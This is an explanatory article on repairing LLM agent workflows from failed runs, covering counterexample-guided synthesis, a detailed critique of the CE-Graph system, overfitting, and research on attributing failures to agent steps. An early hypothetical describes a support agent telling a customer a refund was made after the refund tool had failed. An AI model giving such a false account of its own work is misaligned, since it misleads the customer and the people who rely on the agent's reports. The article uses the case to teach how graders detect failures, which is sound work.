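# Repairing LLM agent workflows from their failures: how the loops work and when they overfit

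## What a repair loop does and where the idea comes from

Failure-driven workflow repair improves a large language model (LLM) agent without retraining the model. An LLM agent is a program in which the model acts over many turns, reading a request, calling tools such as a search engine or a database, and using the results to choose its next action. Retraining is expensive, and often impossible for a company that rents its model, but the text and code around the model are much easier to change. A repair loop changes them automatically, using the agent's failed runs as evidence of what to fix.

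The survey *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) defines a workflow as "an executable organization of multiple steps", such as model calls, retrieval, tool use and checks. A workflow therefore includes the steps, prompts, tools and control flow (the rules for what runs next and when to stop) that a fixed language model uses to carry out a task. Many papers from 2026 use the term "harness" instead. A harness is everything around the fixed model, so it also includes memory, checks and control code that a given task may not need. In practice the two terms overlap a good deal.

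Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes a customer support task that a workflow could handle in four steps: fetch the refund policy, verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most $100, and send a confirmation. Such a workflow can fail by skipping the identity check or refunding too much. A less visible failure occurs when the refund tool returns an error and the model sends the confirmation anyway. The customer reads that the money is on its way, but the database contains no refund. The cause might be a prompt with no instruction for errors, a tool with an unclear error message, or control flow that lets the confirmation go out before the refund has succeeded.

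Every run produces a trace, which is the full record of its messages, tool calls and intermediate results. A grader, which can be code, another language model or a person, then decides whether the run passed. A good grader for the refund task checks the database, because the agent's closing message doesn't prove that the refund was made. Graders can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the user better than the expected answer. A repair loop that acted on this verdict would try to fix a good run.

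The success rate is the share of runs that the grader passes. For a workflow W, with n tasks and k runs of each, the estimate is

ŝ(W) = (1/nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is 1 if run j of task i passes and 0 otherwise. The hat matters, since a finite number of runs gives only an estimate of how often the workflow would succeed.

### The loop

A repair loop starts from a seed workflow, often a deliberately simple one, and runs it on a set of tasks. It keeps each failed task and its trace as a counterexample. For each failure, it writes a failure signature, a short structured description of where and why the run failed. It uses the signatures to group failures into failure modes, which are sets of failures that share a cause and might have the same fix. A language model, called the proposer, reads this evidence and writes edits. Each edit is one proposed change to the workflow, such as a new sentence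 in a prompt or a check that prevents the agent from confirming a refund before the refund exists. The loop runs each edited workflow, measures its success rate, and applies a rule, called the gate, to accept or reject the edit. It then repeats the process from the current workflow until the budget runs out or the gate accepts no further edits.

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case. Its agent, built on MiniMax M2.5, was run on Terminal-Bench-2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. One task was to count the tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in part of a dataset and write the number to a file. The agent explored the dataset at length and stopped without producing the file. Missing output files were a recurring failure, so the proposer, also MiniMax M2.5, rewrote the opening instruction. The old instruction was to inspect the workspace and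 find the smallest relevant place to edit. The new one was to identify the required output and create a first version as early as possible. Under the final harness, which included two other edits, the agent computed the count, wrote the file and read it back before stopping.

Grouping failures is meant to keep the proposer from patching single cases. It takes some care, because two runs can both time out and still need different repairs. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) provides some evidence that grouping helps. Language models had to infer regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. Counterexamples from a verifier improved the results substantially, and clustered counterexamples improved them most. But inferring a pattern is a much better defined problem than running a support desk, and a program can check the answer exactly.

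### Training, validation and test tasks

To judge whether a repaired workflow has improved, we need to know which tasks influenced it. The training set contains the tasks whose traces the proposer may see; papers also call them held-in or search tasks. The validation set contains tasks that the proposer never sees but whose scores decide which edits are kept. The test set is scored only after the loop has ended, so it has no influence on the workflow.

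Papers often call the validation set "held-out", so readers may mistake it for a test set. In *Self-Harness*, a gate accepts an edit only if the number of passed tasks rises on the held-in or held-out split and falls on neither. The proposer never sees the held-out traces, so a gain on that split shows that an edit helps beyond the failures that prompted it. But the gate uses the held-out score to judge every candidate, so an edit that does well on those tasks by chance is more likely to be accepted. On the terminal tasks, the MiniMax agent's held-out success rate rose from 40.5% to 61.9%, or from 17 to 26 passes in 42 attempts. This is a validation result, because the gate had rejected every edit that lowered that rate. For AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across several everyday apps, Zhang and colleagues drew the held-out split from the benchmark's official test partitions, but those tasks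 became validation tasks once the gate used them.

Other papers split the tasks differently. *StarHarness* (2026), which adapts agents to business software, keeps its search tasks separate from a selection step that the proposer can't see and from a final held-out evaluation. It also notes that an earlier system, Meta-Harness, used held-out sets for text classification and mathematics but searched and reported its final Terminal-Bench-2.0 score on the same 89 tasks. The Meta-Harness paper presented that experiment as a discovery setting, where the aim is to find a good harness for a known set of problems. The score is legitimate for that aim, but it doesn't measure performance on new tasks.

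### Origins in program synthesis and model checking

The practice of handing failures back to whatever produces the next candidate comes from formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with proving that programs and circuits behave as they should. In 2006 Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, described a compiler that finishes incomplete programs. The programmer writes a sketch S, with holes where the details are hard to get right, and a separate specification P of what the program should compute. The compiler must find values c for the holes such that the two agree on every input x:

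∃c ∀x: P(x) = S(x, c)

One solver looks for values that are correct on a small set of inputs, starting with a single random input. A second solver searches all possible inputs for one on which those values fail. If there is none, the program is finished and provably correct. Otherwise the failing input, called a counterexample, joins the set, and the next candidate must be correct on every input in the set. The method later became known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

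The University of Washington's *Theory*, a page of course notes, works through a small example, finding a constant c such that c·x = x + x for every integer x. With no inputs collected, the first solver may return c = 0. The verifier returns x = 1, for which the result should be 2. Now c·1 must equal 2, so the first solver returns c = 2, and the verifier finds no counterexample.

The loop must end, because a program with m input bits has only 2ᵐ inputs and each can serve as a counterexample only once. It usually ends far sooner. The compiler needed 655 iterations and about an hour to fill in the 32,768 unknown bits of the lookup tables for one round of the AES cipher. According to the Washington notes, Solar-Lezama named this the bounded-observation hypothesis, which says that for a well-shaped sketch, a small set of inputs is enough to eliminate every wrong candidate. Workflow repair depends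 on a similar assumption, that a few dozen failed tasks can represent all the others, but there is much less to support it.

A few years earlier, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) described a loop that instead revises a simplified model of the system being checked. The goal was to verify hardware designs with too many states to examine one by one, so the tool checks a coarser model that merges some of them. In one example, the model merges a traffic light's green and yellow states into "go". The real light always returns to red, but the coarse model allows it to stay in "go" forever, and the checker returns that endless trace as a counterexample. The tool then tests whether the real system could produce the trace. If it could, the tool reports the error and stops. Here it could not, so the tool splits the merged state to rule out the trace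 and checks again.

Abstraction refinement changes the model used to check a design but leaves the design fixed. Workflow repair is closer to synthesis, where the candidate changes from round to round. Like abstraction refinement, though, workflow repair uses a whole trace, not just a failing input, to determine the next change.

### What LLM workflows lose

In *Failure-Driven Workflow Refinement*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) present CE-Graph, a repair system that draws on this tradition. They note that LLM workflow failures are "stochastic and semantic", whereas program bugs are deterministic. Most of what made the original method safe therefore doesn't carry over to LLM workflows.

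The sketching compiler could guarantee correctness because its verifier covered every input. Nobody can list every message a customer might send to the refund agent, let alone write a formula for the right response to each. The repair loop uses a sample of tasks instead, so when it finds no more failures, that shows only that none remain in the sample.

The proposer is also weaker. A solver cannot return a candidate that violates a recorded counterexample, because the counterexample is one of its constraints. A language model that has read ten failed traces can write an edit that fixes nine of them, or none. The edit may also break a task that used to pass (a regression), and an edit in round five can undo the benefit of one in round two. Running the tasks again is the only way to find out what an edit did.

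Even then the answer is noisy, because the same workflow can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of passing a task will pass three times in a row only about 42% of the time. If a workflow passes a task half the time, an edit with no effect will look like a repair in one case out of four, because the workflow will happen to fail before the edit and pass after it.

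Some researchers have kept the formal checker and replaced only the solver with an LLM, which gives an idea of how much each loss matters. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write heuristic functions for ten families of planning problems, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A heuristic estimates how far a state is from the goal. Each heuristic had to ensure that a search which always moves to a state with a lower estimate never gets stuck before the goal. A checker followed all such paths on each training task, within a limit of 30 seconds, and returned the first state where the search got stuck. The model needed an average of 3.4 attempts per run, while the best earlier method always used 25.

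The loops used only the training tasks to guide edits and decide when to stop, but the finished heuristics kept the property on nearly all of the 900 test tasks, most of which were much larger than the training tasks. So a repair loop can generalise even when an LLM proposes the edits and the sample is limited. These loops had two advantages over a loop that repairs a support agent. They produced an ordinary program that behaves the same way every time, and their checker tested every step along many paths, whereas a typical grader gives one verdict per run.

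A policy can pass a complete checker and still not do what was intended. In *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), an LLM wrote access-control policies, the rules for who may open or change what, and a verifier checked them for every possible request. For each of the 221 benchmark tasks, the loop produced a policy that passed verification. But on 200 cases with independently prepared reference policies, its policy was equivalent to the reference in 178. The verifier compares a policy with a formal target that a person or a model has approved, and that target can differ from what the requirements meant.

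A workflow repaired without a complete checker or a formal target can overfit the sample of tasks used to repair it. Researchers in automatic software repair have seen the same problem in patches that pass the available tests but fail on other inputs.

### From single prompts to whole harnesses

Reflexion and Self-Refine, both from 2023, also feed criticism back to a language model, but they use it to improve the answer to the current task. Reflexion stores verbal feedback for later attempts, and Self-Refine has the model criticise and rewrite its own draft. A repair loop instead changes the workflow used for all later tasks, including ones nobody has seen yet.

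These loops have quickly come to edit more of the agent. In 2023 they mostly edited the prompt. OPRO, for example, gave a language model earlier instructions with their scores and prompted it to write better ones. A year later, TextGrad passed written feedback back through systems with several components. Later methods treated the agent's structure as code. ADAS searched over whole agent designs written as programs, and AFlow did so with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of variants and spends more trials on the branches that have scored well.

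By 2026, repair loops often worked on the whole harness. *HarnessFlow* (2026) surveys HARBOR, which searches over configurations, and PRISM, which edits prompts and the code that guards the boundary between model and tools. In *StarHarness*, the loop may change prompts, tools, subagents (helper agents that take over part of a task) and the execution policy. Letting the loop change more components makes more failures repairable, since rewording a prompt can't fix a broken tool, but it also gives the proposer more ways to fit the tasks it has seen. *HarnessCompass* (2026) cites a recent evaluation in which methods that evolve the full harness often overfitted their search tasks and did poorly on separate ones.

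## One complete loop: CE-Graph

Zhang and colleagues published the repair system CE-Graph in October 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It is a useful first example because it has a definite procedure for every step of the loop. CE-Graph treats a workflow as a graph in which each node is a step, such as a model call with its prompt, and the connections set the order of the steps. Earlier systems such as *AFlow* (2024) search for workflows that score well. Zhang and colleagues object that a score reduces each failed trace to a single bit, so the search has a failure rate but no record of where or why the runs failed, a problem they call "information collapse". CE-Graph keeps some of that detail and uses it to decide what to edit next.

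### From a failed run to an applied edit

Each round starts with a new pool of counterexamples from the current workflow. A language model reads each trace and returns the node v where the failure arose and a short error message z. Zhang and colleagues ask for only these two fields because a narrow request makes the model less likely to invent a diagnosis. If the answer is unreadable or the model's confidence is low, the loop leaves that failure out of the grouping.

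The pair (v, z) then becomes a list of numbers, the failure signature:

σ = onehot(v) ⊕ embed(z)

The one-hot part has one position per node, with a 1 for the failing node and a 0 everywhere else. The other part comes from a text-embedding model, which turns a message into hundreds of numbers so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The symbol ⊕ joins the two lists end to end. For example, if the third node of a four-node workflow gets an addition wrong, the signature begins 0, 0, 1, 0 and continues with the embedding of "the sum was incorrect". Another failure at that node with the message "calculation error" gets a signature close to the first, while the same message from a different node gets one further away.

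The loop now fits a Gaussian mixture to the signatures. This statistical model assumes that the points come from several bell-shaped clouds:

p(σ) = Σⱼ πⱼ N(σ; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

Cloud j has centre μⱼ and a shape given by Cⱼ, and its weight πⱼ is the share of failures that belong to it. CE-Graph uses between 5 and 10 clouds and picks the number with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. It treats each cloud as a failure mode and, in each round, targets the one with the largest weight. Zhang and colleagues call this the densest mode, but a wide, sparse cloud of failures that have little in common can also have a large weight.

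The proposer reads a summary of the target mode, such as "recurring off-by-one errors in loops", and writes N = 5 candidate edits. Each edit must use an operator from a fixed library. RevisePrompt rewrites a node's prompt, InsertNode adds a step and DeleteNode removes one. Engineers can add operators for a particular field, such as one that wraps code in an exception handler. Adapting the library to code generation took about an hour and 50 lines of code. The library limits the kinds of edits more than their content, because RevisePrompt accepts any text.

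To choose among the candidates, the loop draws K = 10 failed tasks from the target mode and runs each edited workflow on all ten. The score of edit Δᵢ is its success rate on them:

V(Δᵢ) = (1/K) Σₖ yᵢₖ

where yᵢₖ is 1 if the workflow with edit Δᵢ passes task k and 0 otherwise. The loop applies the edit with the highest V, measures the new workflow on a validation set, and starts another round. It stops when the last five validation scores have settled, or after 20 rounds.

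In one run on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, about 30% of the failures fell into a mode labelled "incorrect factorization in quadratic equations". One candidate inserted a checking step, but the winning candidate revised the second node's prompt to tell the model to check each factorisation by multiplying out the brackets. According to Zhang and colleagues, this fixed 85% of the failures in that mode and raised accuracy by 4.2% in one round.

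Zhang and colleagues split each benchmark into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test tasks. They seem to take the failures from the training tasks and to have V use those same failures to choose the edit. They use the validation tasks only to decide when to stop the loop, a smaller role than in *Self-Harness*. CE-Graph never evaluates an edit on tasks outside the group of failures that prompted it.

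### Expected failure mass is the failure rate

Zhang and colleagues present CE-Graph as a new kind of optimisation. Instead of maximising a score, they set out to minimise the expected failure mass:

M(W) = ∫ p(σ | W) dσ

Here p(σ | W) describes how the failures of workflow W are distributed over the space of signatures, and the integral sums p over the whole space. The paper compares p to a map with mountains where failures are common. For a perfect workflow the map is flat, with p equal to zero everywhere.

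An ordinary probability density always integrates to 1. If p were the density of signatures among failed runs, M(W) would be 1 for every workflow that ever fails, and there would be nothing to minimise. For the definition to work, p must also include the chance of failing at all:

p(σ | W) = P(W fails) · q(σ | W fails)

where q is the ordinary density among failed runs. Since q integrates to 1,

M(W) = P(W fails) = 1 − P(W succeeds)

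The expected failure mass is therefore the ordinary failure rate, so minimising it is the same as maximising accuracy. Zhang and colleagues nearly say this when they write that the usual score approximates 1 − M(W). The mixture model can't measure M either, because its weights add up to 1 whether the pool holds 300 failures or 3.

CE-Graph thus has the same goal as AFlow but finds edits in a new way. It uses the shape of q to pick a target, which would be impossible with only a score. The paper calls this "gradient-like" descent, but the loop computes no gradient. It picks the largest group of failures, which need not be the group where an edit fixes the most. If the best available edit for a mode with 40 failures fixes 10% of them, it gains four tasks, while an edit that fixes 60% of a mode with 25 failures gains fifteen. To find the steepest descent, the loop would have to try edits on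 several modes and compare the results.

### What Theorem 1 assumes

The paper's main theoretical result concerns a single round. Suppose an edit lowers the failure mass inside the target mode by at least δ, where δ is greater than zero. Then

M(Wₜ₊₁) ≤ M(Wₜ) − δ + ε

where ε limits the extra failures that the edit causes outside the target mode. The proof splits the integral into the part inside the mode and the part outside it, and adds up the two changes.

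The proof assumes that the density varies smoothly from one signature to the next, at a rate of at most L, that an edit changes it by at most B at any point, and that the space of signatures has a finite size. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the effects of an edit stay within a small neighbourhood of the target mode, which is the hardest assumption to accept. It means that an edit aimed at factorisation errors can cause new failures only if they resemble factorisation errors. But an instruction to double-check every factorisation might just as easily make the model lose track in a long counting problem, and that failure would have a quite different signature.

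The theorem assumes the drop of δ, so it doesn't show that the proposer will find an edit that achieves it. It also doesn't show that ε is smaller than δ, and when ε is larger, the bound allows the edited workflow to fail more often than the old one. The paper also leaves unclear how ε depends on L. In the theorem ε grows with L, but one of the bounds in the appendix is proportional to B²/L, which shrinks as L grows.

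Zhang and colleagues extend the result to many rounds by assuming that δ exceeds ε by a fixed margin in every round. Alternatively, the loop could stop once no available edit lowers M by more than a small amount. The algorithm checks neither condition. They concede that a strict proof for a system as random as an LLM workflow "remains an open research challenge", but in the same passage they claim that their method ensures "monotonic improvement". The theorem supports that claim only if every edit does more good than harm, which the algorithm could confirm only by measuring both.

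### Scores against other methods

All the main experiments used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The strongest competitor was MaAS, a system from *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (2025) that assembles a different combination of steps for each question. CE-Graph averaged 86.23% over five benchmarks, and MaAS averaged 83.59%. GSM8K and MultiArith contain arithmetic word problems, while HumanEval and MBPP contain short programming tasks. The last two columns show the number of tasks in each MaAS test set and a tenth of the same tasks, which is the share CE-Graph set aside.

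| Benchmark | Model alone (%) | AFlow (%) | MaAS (%) | CE-Graph (%) | MaAS test tasks | A tenth of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.45 | 91.16 | 92.30 | 93.70 | 1,055 | about 132 |
| MATH | 46.29 | 51.28 | 51.82 | 55.91 | 486 | about 61 |
| MultiArith | 96.85 | 96.22 | 98.80 | 99.20 | 600 | 75 |
| HumanEval | 87.08 | 90.93 | 92.85 | 94.26 | 131 | about 16 |
| MBPP | 71.83 | 81.67 | 82.17 | 88.10 | 341 | about 43 |

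The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the competitors' scores appear to come from an earlier paper, *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet*, which split the tasks differently. The scores of all 16 other methods match that paper's to the second decimal. Both papers also give 77.50 as the average for the model alone, although its five scores average 77.90. The earlier paper used one training task for every four test tasks, and its MATH problems were hard ones selected from four topics. *AFlow* also kept four fifths of the tasks for testing, and *HierFlow* (2026) calls that split common practice. CE-Graph trained on four fifths of the tasks, so it had four times as many to learn from, and its test sets were about an eighth of the size.

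With so few test tasks, chance strongly affects the scores. For a true success rate p measured once on n tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 6.4 percentage points for CE-Graph on 61 MATH problems and 4.9 points on 43 MBPP tasks. CE-Graph led MaAS by 4.1 points on MATH and 5.9 points on MBPP. On HumanEval it led by 1.4 points, when a single task out of 16 is worth more than 6. One pass over 16 or 17 tasks can't produce a score of 94.26%, so that figure must come from repeated runs or a different split. Zhang and colleagues don't explain which.

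The advantage over the model alone is larger, at 9.6 points on MATH and 16.3 on MBPP, so it is less likely to be luck. But some of it may come from the "simple workflow" that CE-Graph started with. The paper doesn't report that workflow's test score, so we can't tell from the table how much the repairs added.

Zhang and colleagues also report the best results on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools such as web search, with the largest gains on the hardest of its three levels. A tenth of the 466 GAIA tasks in the MaAS split would be about 47 tasks across all three levels.

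### Ablations and token costs

An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much worse the rest does. Zhang and colleagues did this for four parts of CE-Graph. Token counts are in thousands and cover the tokens used during optimisation.

| Version | MATH (%) | MATH tokens (thousands) | HumanEval (%) | HumanEval tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CE-Graph | 55.91 | 1,210 | 94.26 | 955 |
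| Without clustering | 51.25 | 1,190 | 91.50 | 940 |
| Without verification | 49.10 | 1,250 | 89.75 | 980 |
| Without structured operators | 47.35 | 1,310 | 87.20 | 1,050 |
| Without the stopping rule | 53.50 | 1,850 | 93.80 | 1,520 |

Clustering, the part that sets CE-Graph apart, accounts for 4.7 points on MATH, about half of the advantage over the model alone. The operator library matters more. Without it, CE-Graph scores only about one point above the model alone on MATH and almost exactly the same as the model alone on HumanEval. Restricting the proposer to a few well-formed kinds of edit therefore seems to help more than modelling the distribution of failures, although these differences come from the same small test sets. On 16 HumanEval tasks, the difference between the best and worst scores would be little more than one task.

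Without the stopping rule, CE-Graph ran longer and scored 2.4 points lower on MATH. The drop could be noise, but harmful later edits would also explain it, and it doesn't fit well with the claim that each round improves the workflow. Zhang and colleagues credit the rule with savings of over 50%. Their figures show that removing the rule raises the cost by more than 50%, which means the rule saves 35% on MATH and 37% on HumanEval. Their discussion of costs also gives CE-Graph's MATH accuracy as 53.5%, the score without the rule, instead of 55.91%.

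CE-Graph's low training token count is hard to reconcile with its algorithm, which runs the workflow on the whole training set every round. The count on MATH is 1.21 million, while *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* reports 5.4 million for MaAS and 62.9 million for AFlow. If CE-Graph used the same MATH problems as MaAS, it had about 484 for training. Twenty rounds without the stopping rule would then need nearly 10,700 runs, including 50 per round to score the edits. At 1.85 million tokens, each run would average about 170, which would have to cover the prompt, the question and the worked solution to a hard problem. By comparison, MaAS used about 4,450 tokens per problem at test time.

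The count may cover only the calls that diagnose failures and write edits, not the workflow's own runs. That would also explain why removing verification, which saves 50 runs a round, didn't reduce the reported cost. If so, the savings over MaAS and AFlow are much smaller than they appear.

### Scoring edits only on the failures they target

The score V measures one part of what an edit does. Let f be the current failure rate and w the share of failures that fall in the target mode. Let u be the fraction of the other failures that the edit fixes, and r the fraction of passing tasks that it breaks. Then

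change in success rate = f·w·V + f·(1 − w)·u − (1 − f)·r

where V now stands for the true fix rate in the target mode. CE-Graph estimates V from ten tasks and never measures u or r before it applies the edit. An edit that repairs eight of the ten target failures wins the round even if it breaks more tasks than it fixes.

The factorisation example suggests that this can matter. The failure mode accounted for 30% of the failures and the edit fixed 85% of those, which should remove about a quarter of all failures. The failure rate on MATH was between 44% (the finished workflow) and 54% (the model alone), so accuracy should have risen by 11 to 14 points, but it rose by 4.2. The edit may have broken other tasks, or it may have worked less well on problems outside the training set. Zhang and colleagues don't report the numbers needed to distinguish these explanations.

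The algorithm also compares the five candidates only with each other, so it applies the best one even if it repairs one failure in ten, or none. The unchanged workflow might do as well by chance, and the highest of five noisy scores tends to be too high. Testing the unchanged workflow as a sixth candidate would take ten more runs per round. Adding ten tasks that currently pass would give at least a rough estimate of r.

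The loop cannot undo an edit. The validation score after each round could reveal a harmful edit, but the algorithm uses these scores only to decide when to stop. It then returns the last workflow, even if an earlier one scored higher. The stopping threshold is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues give a tolerance of 0.01 for the "convergence variance" over five rounds. If the scores are fractions between 0 and 1, a variance of 0.01 is a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and the loop would almost always stop at the first opportunity. If 0.01 is instead the standard deviation, the tolerance is one percentage point, which is sensible.

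As evidence of steady progress, Zhang and colleagues show CE-Graph's accuracy rising smoothly over 20 rounds on GSM8K, MATH and MultiArith, while AFlow's goes up and down. They measured accuracy on E₀, a fixed set of the tasks that the seed workflow failed. The seed workflow scores zero on this set by construction, so any later success counts as progress, including success by luck. The loop was also built to repair failures of this kind, so the curve gives little evidence about new tasks. E₀ contains no task that the seed workflow passed, so the curve doesn't change if an edit breaks one of those tasks.

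A separate comparison comes closer to what is needed by tracking the failure mass outside the target mode, along with validation accuracy, over five independent runs of each method. Zhang and colleagues report that this outside mass stayed low and flat for CE-Graph and rose markedly for the competing methods. If that holds in general, harmful side effects are less common than the design would allow. But they give the result only as curves and don't name the benchmark, and measuring the outside mass in these runs doesn't give the algorithm a way to reject a bad edit.

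### Few failures in a space of many dimensions

Grouping by Gaussian mixture also needs more data than these benchmarks provide. Zhang and colleagues name two different embedding models as their default: BERT, which produces 768 numbers per message, and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which produces 1,536. Even with 768 dimensions, describing the full shape of a single Gaussian takes nearly 300,000 parameters. But if the seed workflow does about as well as the model alone, the 131 HumanEval training tasks give only about 17 failures, the 600 MultiArith tasks about 19, and MATH about 260.

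When a cloud has fewer points than dimensions, its full shape can't be estimated, and the fitting procedure breaks down unless the user restricts the shapes or first compresses the signatures. Zhang and colleagues describe neither step. With 17 failures split among at least five clouds, even the largest cloud may contain fewer than the ten tasks that V requires. Their consistency theorem for the mixture applies as the number of failures grows without limit, but a successful repair loop shrinks the pool of failures every round. They do list the "curse of dimensionality", the difficulty of estimation in high-dimensional spaces, among their approach's limits.

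On MATH, the benchmark with by far the most failures per task, the groups were stable across three embedding models. Groups from the other two models closely matched those from BERT, with adjusted Rand indices of 0.87 and 0.92, where 1 means identical groups and 0 is what chance would give. Final accuracy varied only between 54.75% and 55.91%. This doesn't show that each group has one cause, because all three versions share the same one-hot part and the same error messages. If the model diagnosing a failure picks the wrong node, that error affects all three versions.

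Zhang and colleagues tested CE-Graph's diagnosis in a simulation, where it located 98.5% of failures injected into a workflow that grew from 50 to 1,000 nodes. Each injected failure has one known location, but in a real run, a misread question in the first step may surface as a wrong sum in the fourth, making it much less obvious which node is at fault.

The CE-Graph paper acknowledges that embeddings can fail to separate different reasoning errors, and that some failures, such as hardware timeouts, may not form meaningful groups. Always targeting the most common failure mode can also leave a rare but catastrophic error in place. For the refund agent, a hundred clumsy replies would take priority over one payment to the wrong person. A larger operator library would cover more kinds of failure, but it would also give the proposer more useless edits to try, and the amount of verification grows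 with both N and K.

### No measured transfer

The preprint has two tables on transfer, meaning performance on a model or benchmark that the loop didn't use. In one, workflows repaired with gpt-4o-mini are run on Qwen and Llama models. In the other, a workflow repaired on one benchmark is tested on another. For example, CE-Graph scores 93.82% when transferred from MATH to GSM8K. The accompanying text describes "strong positive transfer" and a strategy that works across a wider class of problems.

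The captions, however, label the CE-Graph numbers for the other models and for the other benchmarks "target projections" that "must be replaced with real experimental data". These placeholders provide no evidence about transfer. The AFlow and MaAS numbers beside them match measurements in *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet*, which makes the projections easy to mistake for results. The ICML abstract by Zhang and colleagues claims gains in robustness and cost on mathematics, code and question answering, but makes no claim about transfer.

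## Collecting failed runs and grouping them by cause

CE-Graph can repair only the failures in its pool, and it can group them sensibly only if a language model correctly identifies the node that caused each one. Other repair loops also depend on collecting failures and finding their causes. Finding the causes is difficult, and even in one of the stronger results from 2026, a model identified the exact step that went wrong in only about half of the failed runs.

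### What goes into the pool

Most loops take their failures from benchmark runs, because a benchmark supplies both the tasks and the grader. Production traces are closer to what users need, but they are rarely marked as successes or failures, and a failure that no user reports looks the same as a success. Even research on deployed workflows relies mostly on test runs. *Diagnosing Failure Root Causes in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Systems* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses 307 failure logs from workflows built on Dify and Coze, two platforms where people assemble agents by connecting blocks on a screen. Only 14 of the logs came from the platforms' users, and the rest came from the researchers' own runs.

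Researchers miss some failures when they remove troublesome tasks from a benchmark. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang and colleagues used 64 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench-2.0, leaving out those that needed images or relied on unstable websites. This made the scores less noisy, but a repair loop is unlikely to produce an edit that handles website outages if none occur in its runs.

The number of runs per task also affects which failures are collected. If a task fails one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the failure, while five runs have a 33% chance. Single runs also add failures to the pool that would not recur on a second run. *Self-Harness* runs each task twice, which helps a little with both problems.

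If a pool contains only failed runs, harmless behaviour can look like a cause of failure. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order twice in 80% of its failed runs. If it also does so in 80% of its successful runs, the double lookup probably isn't the problem. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore records successes as well in STRACE, its system for improving agents with long traces. STRACE estimates how likely the whole task is to fail given an error at a particular step. *Self-Harness* diagnoses only the failures, but it also shows the proposer which passing behaviours an edit should preserve.

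Some runs recorded as failures don't belong in the pool. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool-using tasks, and found that the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure in 12 of them. A diagnosing model that must name a faulty step will name one in these runs too. Grading errors can also put good runs in the pool. For tasks without a reference answer, such as travel planning, Ma and colleagues let several language models vote on whether the run had failed, so a bias shared by most of the judges would produce such errors.

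Like CE-Graph, *Self-Harness* prioritizes the largest groups of failures. It also considers how likely an edit is to help, but it can still address common failures before a rare, severe one. STRACE accounts for severity but defines it as the chance that the task fails, so it treats all failed tasks as equally bad. A team that considers some failures worse than others has to give those failures extra weight itself.

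### Finding the responsible step

Researchers call the search for the step that caused a failure *failure attribution*. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave it a formal definition and a benchmark called Who&When. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep the earlier steps as they were, and adjust the later steps to follow from the correction. If this new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾ succeeds, the mistake at step t was a decisive error. The responsible step is the earliest such mistake:

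t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

The annotators applied the definition by reading the trace and judging what would have happened, without rerunning anything. Because the definition adjusts the later steps "to ensure correctness", it can identify a harmless mistake as the cause if read strictly. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 2, corrects it at step 4 and makes a fatal one at step 9. A run that is correct from step 2 onwards would succeed, so step 2 would count as the cause of the failure. The annotators avoided this by looking for the most serious mistake, which requires judgement.

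Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated most of these systems, one for each task. The remaining runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system that produces much longer traces. Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours annotating the runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations before they discussed the difficult cases.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the responsible agent and step using three methods. In the first, it read the whole trace at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. The third was a binary search, in which it repeatedly chose which half of the remaining trace contained the error. The table gives each method's accuracy when the researchers also gave the model the correct answer to the task, which is often available in a repair loop.

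| Method | Generated systems: agent (%) | Generated systems: step (%) | Magentic-One: agent (%) | Magentic-One: step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole trace at once | 54.3 | 12.5 | 55.2 | 5.3 |
| Step by step | 35.2 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Binary search | 44.1 | 24.0 | 51.7 | 6.9 |

Averaged over all settings, including those where the model wasn't given the correct answer, the best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for identifying the step that caused it was right 14.2% of the time. Reading the whole trace helped the model find the agent, but on the generated systems this method was worse than random guessing at finding the step. In traces of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy at finding the step.

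These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. *FALAT* (2026) reached 46.0% on steps for the generated systems and 29.1% for the hand-built one by searching along the dependencies between steps. In October 2026, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported 72.3% on agents and 52.7% on steps across all 184 runs, using the model GLM-5.2. The best of the seven other methods tested with that model reached 43.5% on steps.

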